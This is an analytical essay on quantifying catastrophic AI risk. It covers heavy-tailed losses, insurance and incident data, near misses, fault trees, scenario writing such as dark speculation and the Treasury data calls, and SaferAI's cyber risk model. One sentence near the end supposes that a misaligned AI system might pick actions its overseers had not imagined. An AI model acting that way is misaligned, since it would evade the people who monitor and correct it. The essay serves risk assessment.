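Survivorship can distort a record even when the risk stays constant. Imagine 100 companies, each with a 5% chance per year of a loss so large that it closes the company. After four years, about 81 remain. An investigator who surveys only those 81 finds 324 company-years without such a loss and puts the upper bound at 0.9% a year, less than a fifth of the true rate. The investigator can correct this by tracing the companies that closed. Nobody can make a similar correction for a catastrophe that would leave no one to study it, because anyone still able to check the record finds it clean. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. It hardly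 matters for an event that kills a thousand people, but for one that would kill everyone, they disagree about how far it weakens the evidence from survival.

### Rare losses and the missing average

Severity would be a separate difficulty even if a few catastrophes had happened. For losses above $1 billion, the tail formula from the discussion of definitions is P(L > x) = (1/x)^α, where L is the loss in billions of dollars. This is a Pareto distribution with tail index α. Under this formula, one event in 100 costs more than 100^(1/α) billion dollars, and the mean loss is α/(α − 1) billion dollars if α is above 1.

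| Tail index α | Loss that one event in 100 exceeds | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| 1.5 | $22 billion | $3 billion |
| 1.1 | $66 billion | $11 billion |
| 1 | $100 billion | Infinite |

No real loss is infinite, so an analyst using an index of 1 has to cap the distribution. The mean is about $8 billion with a cap of $1 trillion and about $12.5 billion with a cap of $100 trillion. The expected loss therefore depends partly on how large the analyst thinks a catastrophe could be, and the analyst can't determine that from past losses.

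Small samples usually understate a heavy-tailed mean because they usually miss the events that produce most of it. With an index of 1.1, only one event in 158 causes a loss above $100 billion, but these losses account for 63% of the mean. A record of ten events has a 94% chance of containing none of them. The average loss in such a record is typically about $4 billion, compared with a true mean of $11 billion. The other 6% of records contain at least one, and their average is usually far too high. An analyst with one record can't tell from the average alone whether it is too low or too high.

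Estimating the tail index first does not solve this problem. If ten losses give a best estimate of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.6. The loss that one event in 100 exceeds could then be anywhere from $6 billion to $600 billion. When a developer states a mean severity, such as the $100 million in the register, the tester should ask which tail index the developer used and recalculate with a lower one.

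### What AI claims and incident counts measure

Allianz Commercial's *Reported AI losses understate the true risk* (2026), which announces a report published in November, describes AI-related insurance claims worth millions of euros. Its examples are accidents blamed on defective AI safety systems in vehicles and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. Allianz Commercial thinks that such cases could easily cost the insurance industry about $100 million in total, and that claims data alone would not put AI among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers.

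The $100 million is a tenth of the property damage or losses that would make a single incident catastrophic under California's SB 53. It is also a projection from open cases. Those cases involve cars and share prices, so we could learn little about pandemics or attacks on power grids even from a complete list of them.

The list is incomplete, however. Allianz Commercial says that AI's part in a loss is often hard to identify or prove, and that insurers may record the loss under cyber, directors' liability, product liability or crime insurance. Chubb, another insurer, tells corporate clients that many AI incidents will look like familiar claims, such as fraud or privacy breaches. IT-Online reports that the same Allianz study divides losses into four categories. In a direct loss, the AI system's own error is the main cause. A related loss arises from wider business or legal problems in which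 AI plays a material part, such as exaggerated claims about a product. In an accelerated loss, AI helps a criminal. A dependency loss begins with another event and worsens because a company relies on AI without an adequate fallback.

Accelerated losses are the closest to the misuse that AI developers worry about, and they may be the hardest to identify. Allianz's *AI Risk* explains that insurers increasingly assume attackers use AI for phishing and writing malicious software, but cannot always verify this. An analyst who searched a claims database for "AI" would therefore miss many relevant cases.

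Insurance records have other gaps for the largest losses. If a policy pays at most $50 million, a $2 billion loss can appear in the insurer's payments as $50 million. Gomes describes the statistical correction for capped data, but it relies on an assumed curve for losses above the cap. Claims also arrive late, so insurers set money aside for events that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. Allianz expects AI losses to lag behind adoption, which would make the newest models look safer than they are.

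Allianz Commercial describes confirmed losses as "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". It has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells insurance against such losses, and its announcement doesn't include an estimate of the unrecognised losses. The claim that losses are going unrecognised is still plausible, since the insurer gives specific reasons why they would. A tester can use it to reject a low claims total as proof of safety, but not to calculate how much to scale up the confirmed losses.

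Incident databases cover events that never led to an insurance claim. Allianz Commercial cites counts from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which recorded 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. Incidents rose by about 150% in two years, but AI use also grew. Surveys that Jia and colleagues cite found that 33% of organisations used generative AI in at least one business function in 2023, 65% in early 2024 and 71% in 2025. Dividing the counts by these percentages gives about 5.4, 4.7 and 6.4 incidents per percentage point of adoption, with no clear trend. This adjustment is crude because it ignores how heavily each organisation uses AI and because many incidents are unrelated to businesses. Still, it shows that the raw counts are weak evidence that AI use is becoming more dangerous.

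The mix of incidents has also changed. TIME found that reports of malicious use, particularly scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022, and that since 2023 incidents involving deepfake video had outnumbered those involving self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Scams do real harm, but nobody has shown that their number correlates with the rate of catastrophes.

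These databases are even less useful for severity. *How is AI harming us?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, explains that the initiative's tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection. According to the AI Incident Database, each incident is sent to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice, once to summarise and classify the harm and once to rate its severity. These severity scores cannot be added up like dollars or deaths. In the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the number of incidents with moderate or high scores in several categories of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. An analyst can use that finding to decide where to look for serious cases, but not to estimate the tail index of their cost.

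### Near misses

When accidents are too rare to count, engineers count near misses, also called precursors. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators at first misread what was happening. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators recovered. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the reactor core melted.

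The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed such precursors since 1979. Plant operators are legally required to report certain faults. Analysts enter each reported fault into a risk model of the plant and calculate how likely core damage was, given that fault. An event counts as a precursor if the probability was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000. In 2002 inspectors found that acid had corroded through the steel lid of the Davis-Besse reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission's analysts put the probability of core damage at about six in 1,000.

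Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimated accident rate. In an invented example, an AI developer records 12 near misses in three years and judges that each had a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe. The estimated rate is 12 × 0.01 / 3, or 0.04 a year, whereas three years without a catastrophe would alone allow any rate up to 1 a year. The more precise estimate depends entirely on the developer's 1% judgment. The rate would be 0.4 a year if the right figure were 10%, and 0.004 if it were 0.1%.

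Nuclear analysts can use the failure records of pumps, valves and generators to work out how likely an incident was to lead to a severe accident, but an AI developer has no comparable records for its safeguards. An analyst who treated the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face as a precursor would therefore have to guess how likely the model was to go on to cause far greater harm.

Defences can also change how many near misses occur for each disaster. Allianz's head of cyber claims told IT-Online in 2025 that a ransomware attack that reaches data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one that a company contains early. At that ratio, the average attack would cost about 11 times as much as a contained one if companies contained 99% of attacks, and about 51 times as much if they contained 95%. That fall in containment would barely change the number of near misses, but it would multiply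 losses by almost five. Allianz Commercial's 2026 announcement applies the same figure to "AI-enhanced" ransomware. Since the figure was already in use for ransomware generally, it is not evidence that AI has made attacks more expensive.

Near misses are still the most promising data for developers to collect, particularly because some dangers appear only in use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that abilities may emerge unexpectedly after a model's release and create kinds of incident that no audit had anticipated. But Carpenter and colleagues estimate that medicine took over a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count the harms of drugs. Until AI has something similar, a rise in reported near misses may mean only that staff have become better at reporting them.

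### Losses borrowed from other fields

An analyst who has no data on AI losses can also borrow from a field that has some. Cyberattacks are the obvious choice, since AI may make familiar attacks cheaper and faster. Weiss cites annual insured losses from ransomware of $500 million in 2019 and between $4 billion and $6 billion in 2025. An actuary who had fitted a stable model to the 2019 figures would have underestimated losses by a factor of about ten within six years, even without an unprecedented event. This precedent is useful for a stress test because it documents how large an error a change in criminal methods can cause.

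Past IT outages provide evidence about how many organisations depend on one supplier and how much each hour of disruption costs. Weiss describes recent failures at Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as near misses for insurers, meaning that one fault could have produced claims from many clients at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

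Whether a figure from a past loss is valid depends on which part of the scenario it describes. A three-day outage at a hospital network costs much the same whether a bad update or an AI-assisted attacker caused it, so the analyst can reasonably use the cost per day from a past outage. The length of the disruption is less transferable, because CrowdStrike was trying to repair the damage from its update and an attacker would try to prolong it. The rate is the least transferable, because accidental failures aren't timed to do the most damage, as an attack could be. A developer that bases its severity figure on past attacks on single firms may have the right cost for one firm, but it is also assuming that an attack would affect only one.

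### The banks' once-in-1,000-years loss

Banks have already tried to estimate extreme losses from short records, with far more data than AI developers have. In its Basel II rules of 2004, the Basel Committee let banks use their own models, with their supervisor's approval, to calculate the capital they needed for operational risk. This is the risk of loss from failed processes, staff or systems, or from outside events, and it includes fraud, fines and computer failures. Each model had to estimate the 99.9% annual loss, which a bank would expect to exceed once in 1,000 years. The rules required five years of the bank's own loss data, or three when it first started using its own model.

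Many banks fitted one distribution to how often losses occurred and another to how large they were, then simulated the annual total, as insurers do. Because their own records were short, the rules also required them to use other institutions' losses, scenarios written by experts, and information about the quality of their controls.

A hypothetical example shows why the results were unstable. Suppose a bank has 100 losses above $1 million each year, so it has 500 after five years. The losses follow a Pareto distribution, and the bank's best estimate of the tail index is 1.2. To find the 99.9% annual loss, it has to estimate roughly the size of loss that only one event in 100,000 exceeds, although it has seen only 500 events. With 500 losses, the 95% range for the index is only about 1.1 to 1.3, but an index of 1.1 gives a loss of about $35 billion and an index of 1.3 gives about $7 billion.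 Using a lognormal curve instead might change the answer even more, and both curves may fit 500 ordinary losses well enough that the bank can't tell which is right.

Banks' capital thus depended heavily on modelling choices, and banks had a reason to prefer the choices that led to less capital. In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to withdraw the internal models, citing their complexity and the lack of comparability between banks, and in 2017 it replaced them with a standard formula. The formula starts from a measure of the bank's size based on its income and financial statements. It can then adjust the result for the bank's average losses over ten years, but national authorities may switch that adjustment off, as the European Union and Britain have done.

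Some models of extreme loss may still be useful despite this history. The regulators needed figures that they could compare across banks, and a size-based formula provided them, although it did not forecast any one bank's losses better. An AI developer can't use such a formula to decide whether to release a model. If banks with hundreds or thousands of recorded losses could not reach stable figures for a once-in-1,000-years loss, a developer with no recorded catastrophe has no basis for deriving such a figure from its own loss history.

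### Harms that are common enough to count

Loss data work much better for harms that would show up often. Suppose reviewers examine 30,000 randomly chosen conversations with a model and find none in which it supplied working attack code. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the safeguards' failure rate, provided that the reviewers would have recognised such code. If users hold 100 million conversations a month, that bound still allows up to 10,000 failures a month, so the developer needs a much larger sample before it can call them rare.

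Data can also refute a model that predicts too many events, but a short record without a catastrophe rules out only high rates, as in Kaplan's example of the mice. If a model predicts one catastrophe a year, the chance of four years without one is only 1.8%, so an analyst has good reason to reject the model. The chance is 67% if the model predicts one catastrophe in ten years, and 99.6% if it predicts one in 1,000 years.

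Testing a model's predictions about smaller losses is often more productive. Suppose a developer uses a Pareto distribution with an index of 1 to model losses above $5 million, and predicts one loss above $1 billion every 50 years. The model then predicts four losses above $5 million a year, 200 times as many. If a careful search finds none in four years, the model is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of that result under the model is about one in nine million. With an index of 0.5 and the same rate of losses above $1 billion, the model predicts only 0.28 losses above $5 million a year, and the chance of seeing none in four years is about 32%. The absence of small losses is therefore strong evidence against the first model but only weak evidence against the second, in which a larger share of losses are catastrophic.

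## Building scenarios for events that have never happened

An analyst with no past catastrophes to count can still describe how one might happen and break that scenario into smaller events that people know something about. Perhaps no region has ever lost all its hospitals at once, but each hospital knows how often its backups fail a test. Safety engineers break down accidents this way using fault trees and event trees. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used both to estimate the probability of reactor accidents far worse than any on record.

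### Working backwards and forwards

To draw a fault tree, the analyst writes a harm at the top and works backwards, asking at each level what would have to happen for the event above to occur. Causes that must all be present meet at an "and" gate, and causes that are each enough on their own meet at an "or" gate. To draw an event tree, the analyst starts with one cause and works forwards, asking at each safeguard or turning point whether it works and drawing one branch for yes and another for no. Every route through the tree ends in an outcome with its own severity.

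Suppose a caterer wants to know how likely a wedding guest with a nut allergy is to die. (All the figures are invented.) The fault tree has "the guest eats nuts" at the top. The kitchen contaminates the guest's special meal at 2% of weddings, which is enough on its own. At 3% of weddings, a waiter brings the ordinary meal, which contains nuts, but the guest eats it only if a check against the name card also fails, which happens one time in ten. The waiter's mistake therefore adds 0.3%, so the guest eats nuts at about 2.3% of weddings.

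To draw the tree, the caterer has to decide where the check belongs. The check can catch a wrong plate but not nuts on the right one. A caterer who added the two hazards to get 5%, then assumed the check stopped 90% of them, would get 0.5%, less than a quarter of the correct figure. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it assumes its filter will stop an attacker who has stolen a copy of the model and runs it without the filter.

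For the event tree, the caterer starts with contaminated meals and works forwards. Of 10,000 guests who eat one, 8,000 have no severe reaction. Someone has an adrenaline pen for 1,500 of the other 2,000. An ambulance reaches 450 of the remaining 500 in time, and 50 die. Since the kitchen contaminates the meal at 2% of weddings, this route causes one death per 10,000 weddings. Each figure has to apply to the cases that reach that step. If weddings without a pen tend to be in remote places, the ambulance will arrive late more often than it does overall.

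Working forwards can also reveal harms that nobody chose at the start. The cook may have used the same knife for every nut-free plate. Five guests would then fall ill, and the building has only two adrenaline pens.

The analyst stops dividing a step once somebody can estimate it from records, a test or relevant experience. "The ambulance arrives late" needs no further causes because the ambulance service records its response times. "The kitchen contaminates the meal" may need splitting into knives, fryers and worktops, which an inspector could watch separately. Splitting too finely can lead the analyst to underestimate the risk. A chain of ten steps, each with an even chance, has a probability of about one in 1,000, and an analyst who has drawn only that chain may overlook a dozen others that lead to the same harm.

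For the developer whose model can write attack code, the harm might be a three-day shutdown of a region's hospitals. Someone has to want the shutdown, have working code and get past the hospitals' defences, and the hospitals have to fail to restore their systems quickly. All four causes are necessary, so they meet at an "and" gate. The code could come from the developer's model, a rival's model or a skilled programmer, so those sources meet at an "or" gate. The developer can then see how much of the risk its own safeguards could remove. If the analyst instead works forwards from a new jailbreak, the tree soon spreads beyond hospitals, because anyone who reads about the jailbreak can use it to attack banks or water companies in the same month.

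### The dark speculation cycle

Someone still has to think of the harm at the top of the fault tree and the cause at the start of the event tree. Carpenter and colleagues propose a standing institution for this work, which they call dark speculation. In their scheme, events move in one direction, from unimagined to imagined to observed. Given enough time, every possible catastrophe would happen and so become known. Speculation aims to imagine as many as possible before they happen.

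An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or part of a government, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. It sends the story to a community of underwriters, the people who decide what risks an insurer will accept and at what price. They estimate the probability of the event over a stated period and the loss if it happens. Meanwhile, they watch for real events and update their estimates of those. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story and starts on the next story.

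Carpenter and colleagues require each story to specify the people, machines and natural forces involved, what each does, in what order and in what surroundings. A story is, in effect, a single route through an event tree with the places and quantities filled in. They are most interested in stories with a pivotal action, meaning something a person or machine does without which the loss would not have followed. A safeguard could work at that point, so a developer may learn from the story even if it distrusts the numbers attached.

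### The estimator and the analyst who relies on history

The mathematical model extends the compound Poisson process from the first section. For each category of catastrophe, it represents the position of society, or of whoever bears the losses, as

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N),

where αt is a steady trend, σw(t) is small random variation, and the Z terms are sudden losses, or jumps. The jumps arrive at an average rate of λ and have a mean size of ξ. Carpenter and colleagues deliberately set the gradual part aside and estimate only the jumps. An AI harm that builds up slowly, without any single disaster, therefore falls outside the exercise.

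After each round, the agency calculates what they call the process-knowable risk estimate. Its catastrophic part is the sum of rate times mean loss over the observed risks, plus the same sum over the imagined ones. They compare it with the estimate of an analyst who relies on history and notices each imagined risk only with probability π. This analyst's total is too low, relative to the agency's, by

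(1 − π) × λ × ξ

for each imagined risk.

In an invented example, small AI incidents happen twice a year and cost $10 million each, so they contribute $20 million to the expected annual loss. The underwriters expect the first of the writers' three stories to happen once every 20 years at a cost of $200 million, the second once every 100 years at $2 billion, and the third once every 500 years at $10 billion. The stories add $10 million, $20 million and $20 million, which brings the expected annual loss to $70 million. An analyst who knows only the history would estimate $20 million, and one with π = 0.3 would estimate $35 million on average.

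Carpenter and colleagues also show that the history-only analyst underestimates how much losses vary. If every event in the example costs exactly its mean, the standard deviation of the annual loss is about $14 million without the stories and about $490 million with them. Adding the stories multiplies the expected loss by 3.5 and the standard deviation by about 35, and the standard deviation matters more to anyone who has to survive a bad year.

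These proofs establish a shortfall relative to the agency's estimate, not to the true risk, and leaving positive terms out of a sum always gives a smaller total. If the underwriters have made all three rates ten times too high, the true expected loss is $25 million, so the analyst who ignored the stories is $5 million too low and the agency is $45 million too high. Carpenter and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the history-only analyst cannot estimate the imagined losses better than the speculators can.

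They do allow for mistakes in the estimated losses, but only for random ones, which make the estimate less precise without pushing it up or down on average. If all the underwriters trained on hurricanes and data breaches, they may all misjudge an AI catastrophe in the same direction, and adding more underwriters would not correct the error.

If the history-only analyst gradually gets better at noticing risks, speculation helps most in the early rounds. The agency should keep speculating as long as the expected benefit of the next round, including any new safeguards, exceeds the cost of the writing and underwriting. The rule is sensible but hard to apply because the benefit depends on a catastrophe that nobody has yet imagined.

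Carpenter and colleagues have not run the cycle on AI risks or compared its estimates with later losses. They suggest that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useless.

### Separating the writers from the underwriters

Someone who has spent a month writing a pandemic scenario is a poor judge of how likely the pandemic is. In the scheme, the underwriters take no part in the writing, so they can give a frightening scenario a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues think this would calm exaggerated fears about AI as well as expose neglected risks.

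In their abstract, Carpenter and colleagues say the analysis reveals the value of independence, among other things, but their model assumes independence. The calming effect also depends on the assumption that underwriters estimate the rate more accurately for larger catastrophes. The opposite seems at least as likely, because underwriters have fewer comparable events to draw on for a global disaster than for a local one. Carpenter and colleagues concede that if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, an analyst who never speculated might avoid a false alarm that the agency would raise, particularly in the early rounds.

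Even without the model, there is reason to separate writing a scenario from judging its likelihood, because people tend to defend what they have written. A developer can do this easily by giving the two tasks to different staff and keeping the writers' views on likelihood out of the text. The underwriters will still need to ask about missing facts, such as how many hospitals use the affected software, but they can ask in writing.

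### The terrorism data calls

American insurers already do part of this work. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government pays part of insurers' losses from a large terrorist attack. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains that there have been too few terrorism losses for insurers to estimate the risk from claims. Every year since 2017, the Treasury has therefore asked insurers to calculate their losses from a hypothetical attack. The scenario is new each year, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

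The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes terrorists who hijack a cargo aircraft, blow it up above a cluster of data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, and simultaneously release malicious software against a large cloud provider. Treasury gives insurers the date, the location, the share of property destroyed at various distances, and the proportions of workers killed and injured. In the scenario, a quarter of the cloud service returns after 18 hours, another quarter after 36 hours, another after three days and the rest after seven. Treasury tells insurers to leave out ransom payments, legal liability and fines, and to allow for customers with their own backup systems.

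Each insurer reports its total projected loss. It also reports how much its policyholders would bear, how much it and its reinsurers would each pay below and above the point at which government help begins, and how much it would claim from the government. It gives these figures separately for cyber policies and for property and workers' compensation, and then combines them.

Because the assumptions are explicit, a tester can change one and see how the result changes. The recovery schedule implies an average outage of 73.5 hours. If the last quarter of the service took 30 days to return instead of seven, the average would be 211.5 hours, nearly three times as long.

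The Federal Insurance Office reports projected property and workers' compensation losses of $828.0 million for foreign specialist insurers, $721.7 million for larger American insurers and $38.4 million for captives (insurers owned by the companies they cover). The total is about $1.59 billion, close to the $1.52 billion projected the year before for an attack in Newark. Small insurers did not have to answer.

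The cyber figures need more care when added together, because the Treasury told each insurer to choose the cloud provider whose failure would cost it the most. This is reasonable for testing a single insurer. But if one insurer chooses Amazon and another chooses Microsoft, the sum of their losses is larger than the failure of either provider would cause. A scenario meant to estimate the total loss from one event has to name the same provider for every insurer.

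Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to run a similar exercise for AI. They report that at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond and that the programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. They also argue that the damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon would resemble damage from other causes that insurers already have to estimate. Their argument is persuasive for property and lost business, but they accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off further disasters, while each data call covers one bounded attack.

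They also say that underwriting would play down the least plausible catastrophes, but the precedent doesn't support this claim. Companies filling in the form estimate what the Ashburn attack would cost, but not how likely it is. The data calls are therefore good evidence that hundreds of companies can estimate the severity of an event that has never happened, but no evidence that underwriters can estimate its frequency, which is the part of dark speculation meant to restrain the writers. A developer that also wants frequencies needs a structured way to get them from experts.

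The answers also cover only insured losses, so a developer using the method would have to ask for deaths separately.

### Scenarios written for AI

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, surveyed its members about AI in 2025. It wrote 65 short scenarios and invited members to answer questions on those within their expertise. It received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. It analysed only the four scenarios with the most responses, which had between six and 19 each. The survey scored scenarios out of five for viability (how plausible they were) and magnitude.

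| Scenario | Viability | Magnitude | Respondents who thought losses could reach the full policy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's clients bad advice | 2.82 | 3.8 (medium) | 58% |
| Products designed or made by AI cause harm, and the maker recalls them | 1.45 | 3.15 (medium) | 50% |
| A self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.6 | 3.15 (medium) | 36% |
| An AI malfunction halts a company's systems | 3.42 | 2.87 (minor) | 25% |

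The analysis rated every scenario as minor or medium. Several choices in the survey would have produced modest ratings however large the biggest AI risks are, so the results offer developers little reassurance about those risks, even though they come from people who price risk for a living.

Respondents gave the loss as a percentage of a typical policy's limit, so the highest possible answer was that one client would use up one policy. An accident that used up 10,000 policies at once would receive the same score. Averaging also made the results look milder. For the system failure, three-eighths of respondents expected a loss of less than 15% of the limit, a quarter expected up to 50%, and a quarter up to 100%. The remaining eighth, judging by the score, chose the lowest band, below 2.5%. With each answer taken at the top of its band, the average loss is 43% of the limit, which is high for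 a loss labelled "minor", and over half of that average comes from the quarter who chose the top band.

The selection of scenarios matters even more. The full list published by the Lloyd's Market Association consists mainly of accidents affecting a single client, such as a smart thermostat that damages a painting. Six entries are marked "Removed from scenario list", with no reason given. Two of these involved combined losses across many casualty or property policies, one was a power cut caused by an AI malfunction, and one was the use of AI to plan or carry out terrorism. Some broader scenarios remained, including a systemic failure of automated vehicles and more frequent and severe cyberattacks, but none of them were among the four that drew the most responses.

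The ratings are therefore fairly weak evidence about ordinary business mistakes, since many respondents found the questions difficult and insurers know little about how their clients use AI. They provide almost no evidence about catastrophes. The members also sell the policies concerned, although it is hard to tell whether that would lead them to overstate or understate the losses.

Scenario writers who start from something that many companies share produce a different set. In its work on cyberterrorism, the Federal Insurance Office models ransomware that strikes through an email provider, ransomware against a widely used operating system, and a leading issuer's sudden withdrawal of digital certificates, which would leave browsers unable to recognise genuine websites. Each could hit thousands of policyholders at once. Carpenter and colleagues start from the harm instead, and suggest disruption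 of transport, compromised energy systems, new pathogens and military escalation. The Lloyd's list contains no engineered pathogen. Before comparing two sets of ratings, a tester should check whether the writers were looking for events of the same size.

### Vivid stories

Detail helps people estimate damage but can mislead them about probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's average estimate was more than three times the first's, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to picture.

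Dark speculation has this problem because Carpenter and colleagues want "thick" stories. In their model, extra detail makes the loss estimates more precise but doesn't change the average. Detail also makes it unclear what the underwriter should estimate. An attack on a named building at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday has a probability close to zero. If the underwriter uses that probability, the story adds almost nothing to the expected loss, however serious the danger it illustrates.

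The writers can avoid this by attaching each story to a class of events, such as "any attack that disables a major cloud provider for at least three days". The underwriters use the story to estimate the damage and the class to estimate the rate. The classes must not overlap, or the agency will count the same catastrophe twice. Because the story is only one member of its class, the underwriters should also consider how much worse or milder other events in the class might be.

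### Lists copied from the past

People asked to imagine a disaster tend to describe one they remember. Carpenter and colleagues borrow the writer Nassim Taleb's phrase "the Lucretius problem" for the belief that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen. The data calls show some of this influence. The 2026 scenario begins with a hijacked aircraft, as did the attacks that led to the programme, though the target and the simultaneous cyberattack are new. The Lloyd's Market Association based some of its scenarios on events that had happened or might have, and asked its underwriting committees to confirm that each was technically viable. Committees applying this test can reject impossible scenarios, but they may also reject dangers they do not understand.

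Carpenter and colleagues recommend using teams with different backgrounds, having outsiders scrutinize how the teams look for scenarios, and working on several categories of risk in parallel. The formula for the history-only analyst's shortfall supports working in parallel, because the shortfalls add up across categories. Suppose four categories each have $20 million of expected annual loss that doesn't appear in the historical record. A team that writes twelve scenarios about pathogens may estimate that category very well but count the other $60 million as zero. Writing three scenarios for each category would make the pathogen estimate rougher but the total much more accurate.

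They argue that even biased speculation is better than none, as long as it produces new scenarios. Such speculation does widen the range of scenarios covered, but it is less clear that it improves decisions, because a developer with ten scenarios about dramatic attacks and none about dull failures may spend its safety budget on the attacks.

### What the list leaves out

Writing scenarios cannot prove that a list of them is complete, and the process-knowable estimate by definition excludes catastrophes no one has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues admit that analysts who have speculated for years may become overconfident and underestimate how much they have missed.

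Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many scenarios they have both missed, using a method biologists use to count fish. For example, if one team lists 30 ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and the other lists 24, with 18 in common, the second team found 60% of the first team's list. If it also found 60% of all possible scenarios, its 24 imply a total of about 40. The two lists together contain 36, so about four are missing. Teams that read the same papers will overlap more than independent teams would, so the true number missing is probably higher. The method also ignores severity, and a missing scenario could be worse than any on the lists.

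A developer should therefore add an allowance for unlisted scenarios to its estimate, under Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Near misses can help to set its size. If the developer records 20 near misses in a year and five of them fit no scenario on its list, the listed scenarios account for only three-quarters of the near misses. The developer could then raise its modelled rate by a third. This assumes that catastrophes are no more likely than near misses to fall outside the list, which is optimistic. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI system might favour the actions its overseers had not imagined, so they would keep some scenarios secret, even though their own cycle depends on publishing scenarios.

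The allowance is crude, but it can change a decision. A developer with a modelled loss of $8 million a year is under a limit of $10 million. If the unlisted scenarios are as costly on average as the listed ones, raising the rate by a third brings the loss to about $10.7 million, which is over the limit.

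## Estimating frequency and severity from expert judgement and test results

To judge a scenario, a developer needs to know its frequency and severity, and how much the developer's own model changes them. SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk management, published a method for this in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method's six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

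### SaferAI's six steps

The analyst first chooses scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. SaferAI's example lists allow 560 combinations. For the cyber study, SaferAI kept nine, mostly attacks that already happen and that AI could plausibly make easier. In one, a gang of about ten criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a web application, steals and encrypts its data, and demands about $100,000.

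Next, the analyst splits the scenario into parameters that somebody can estimate:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

SaferAI further splits the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between machines. The analyst estimates the probability of each step assuming the previous one has worked, then multiplies the probabilities, as in an event tree.

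In the third step, the analyst sets a baseline by estimating every parameter for a world where attackers get no real help from AI. Past incidents, police reports and security companies' figures are useful here. Without a baseline, a developer couldn't tell how much of the risk would exist without that help.

The analyst then picks an indicator of AI ability for each parameter. SaferAI used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. SaferAI ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark.

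In the fifth step, experts map the indicator to the parameter. They estimate the parameter's value assuming that attackers have full access to an AI model and that a given task is the hardest one it can reliably solve. Their estimates at five levels of difficulty form a curve. When a new model comes out, the analyst can run the benchmark and read the new value off the curve without consulting the experts again. SaferAI had tried the idea on a smaller scale in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which linked one benchmark to one parameter. The full version is laborious, since the ransomware scenario alone requires 50 estimates from each expert, all with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds.

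The last step is Monte Carlo aggregation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are about the average annual harm. The spread doesn't include random variation from year to year, so a developer can't use it to find the chance of losing more than $1 billion in a particular year.

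SaferAI simplifies its method by assuming that attackers have bypassed all the AI model's safeguards and that defenders do not respond with AI of their own, both of which overstate the harm. It also leaves out the likelihood that easier attacks will attract more attackers, which understates the harm.

### Results for cyberattacks

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated only the ransomware scenario for small companies, while language models simulating experts estimated the other eight scenarios. The study compared the baseline with AI as it stood in October 2025, when the best models solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and with a future AI that solves every task in both benchmarks.

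In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 raised the expected harm. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, where AI can write personalized messages and research the victims. This result needs caution because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, so the experts had to infer skill at phishing from skill at breaking software.

Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. Part of the reason given was that unreliable AI tools might slow down skilled attackers. But the fall also came partly from the way the language models stated their uncertainty. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, SaferAI uses a PERT distribution, whose mean is

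(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose the baseline damage is between $10,000 and $2 million and most likely $100,000. The mean is about $402,000. If an estimator then raises the most likely value to $120,000 but gives a range of only $50,000 to $300,000, the mean drops to about $138,000. The estimator has said that AI makes the typical attack worse, and the calculation shows a fall of two-thirds. SaferAI found that its language models often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline in this way.

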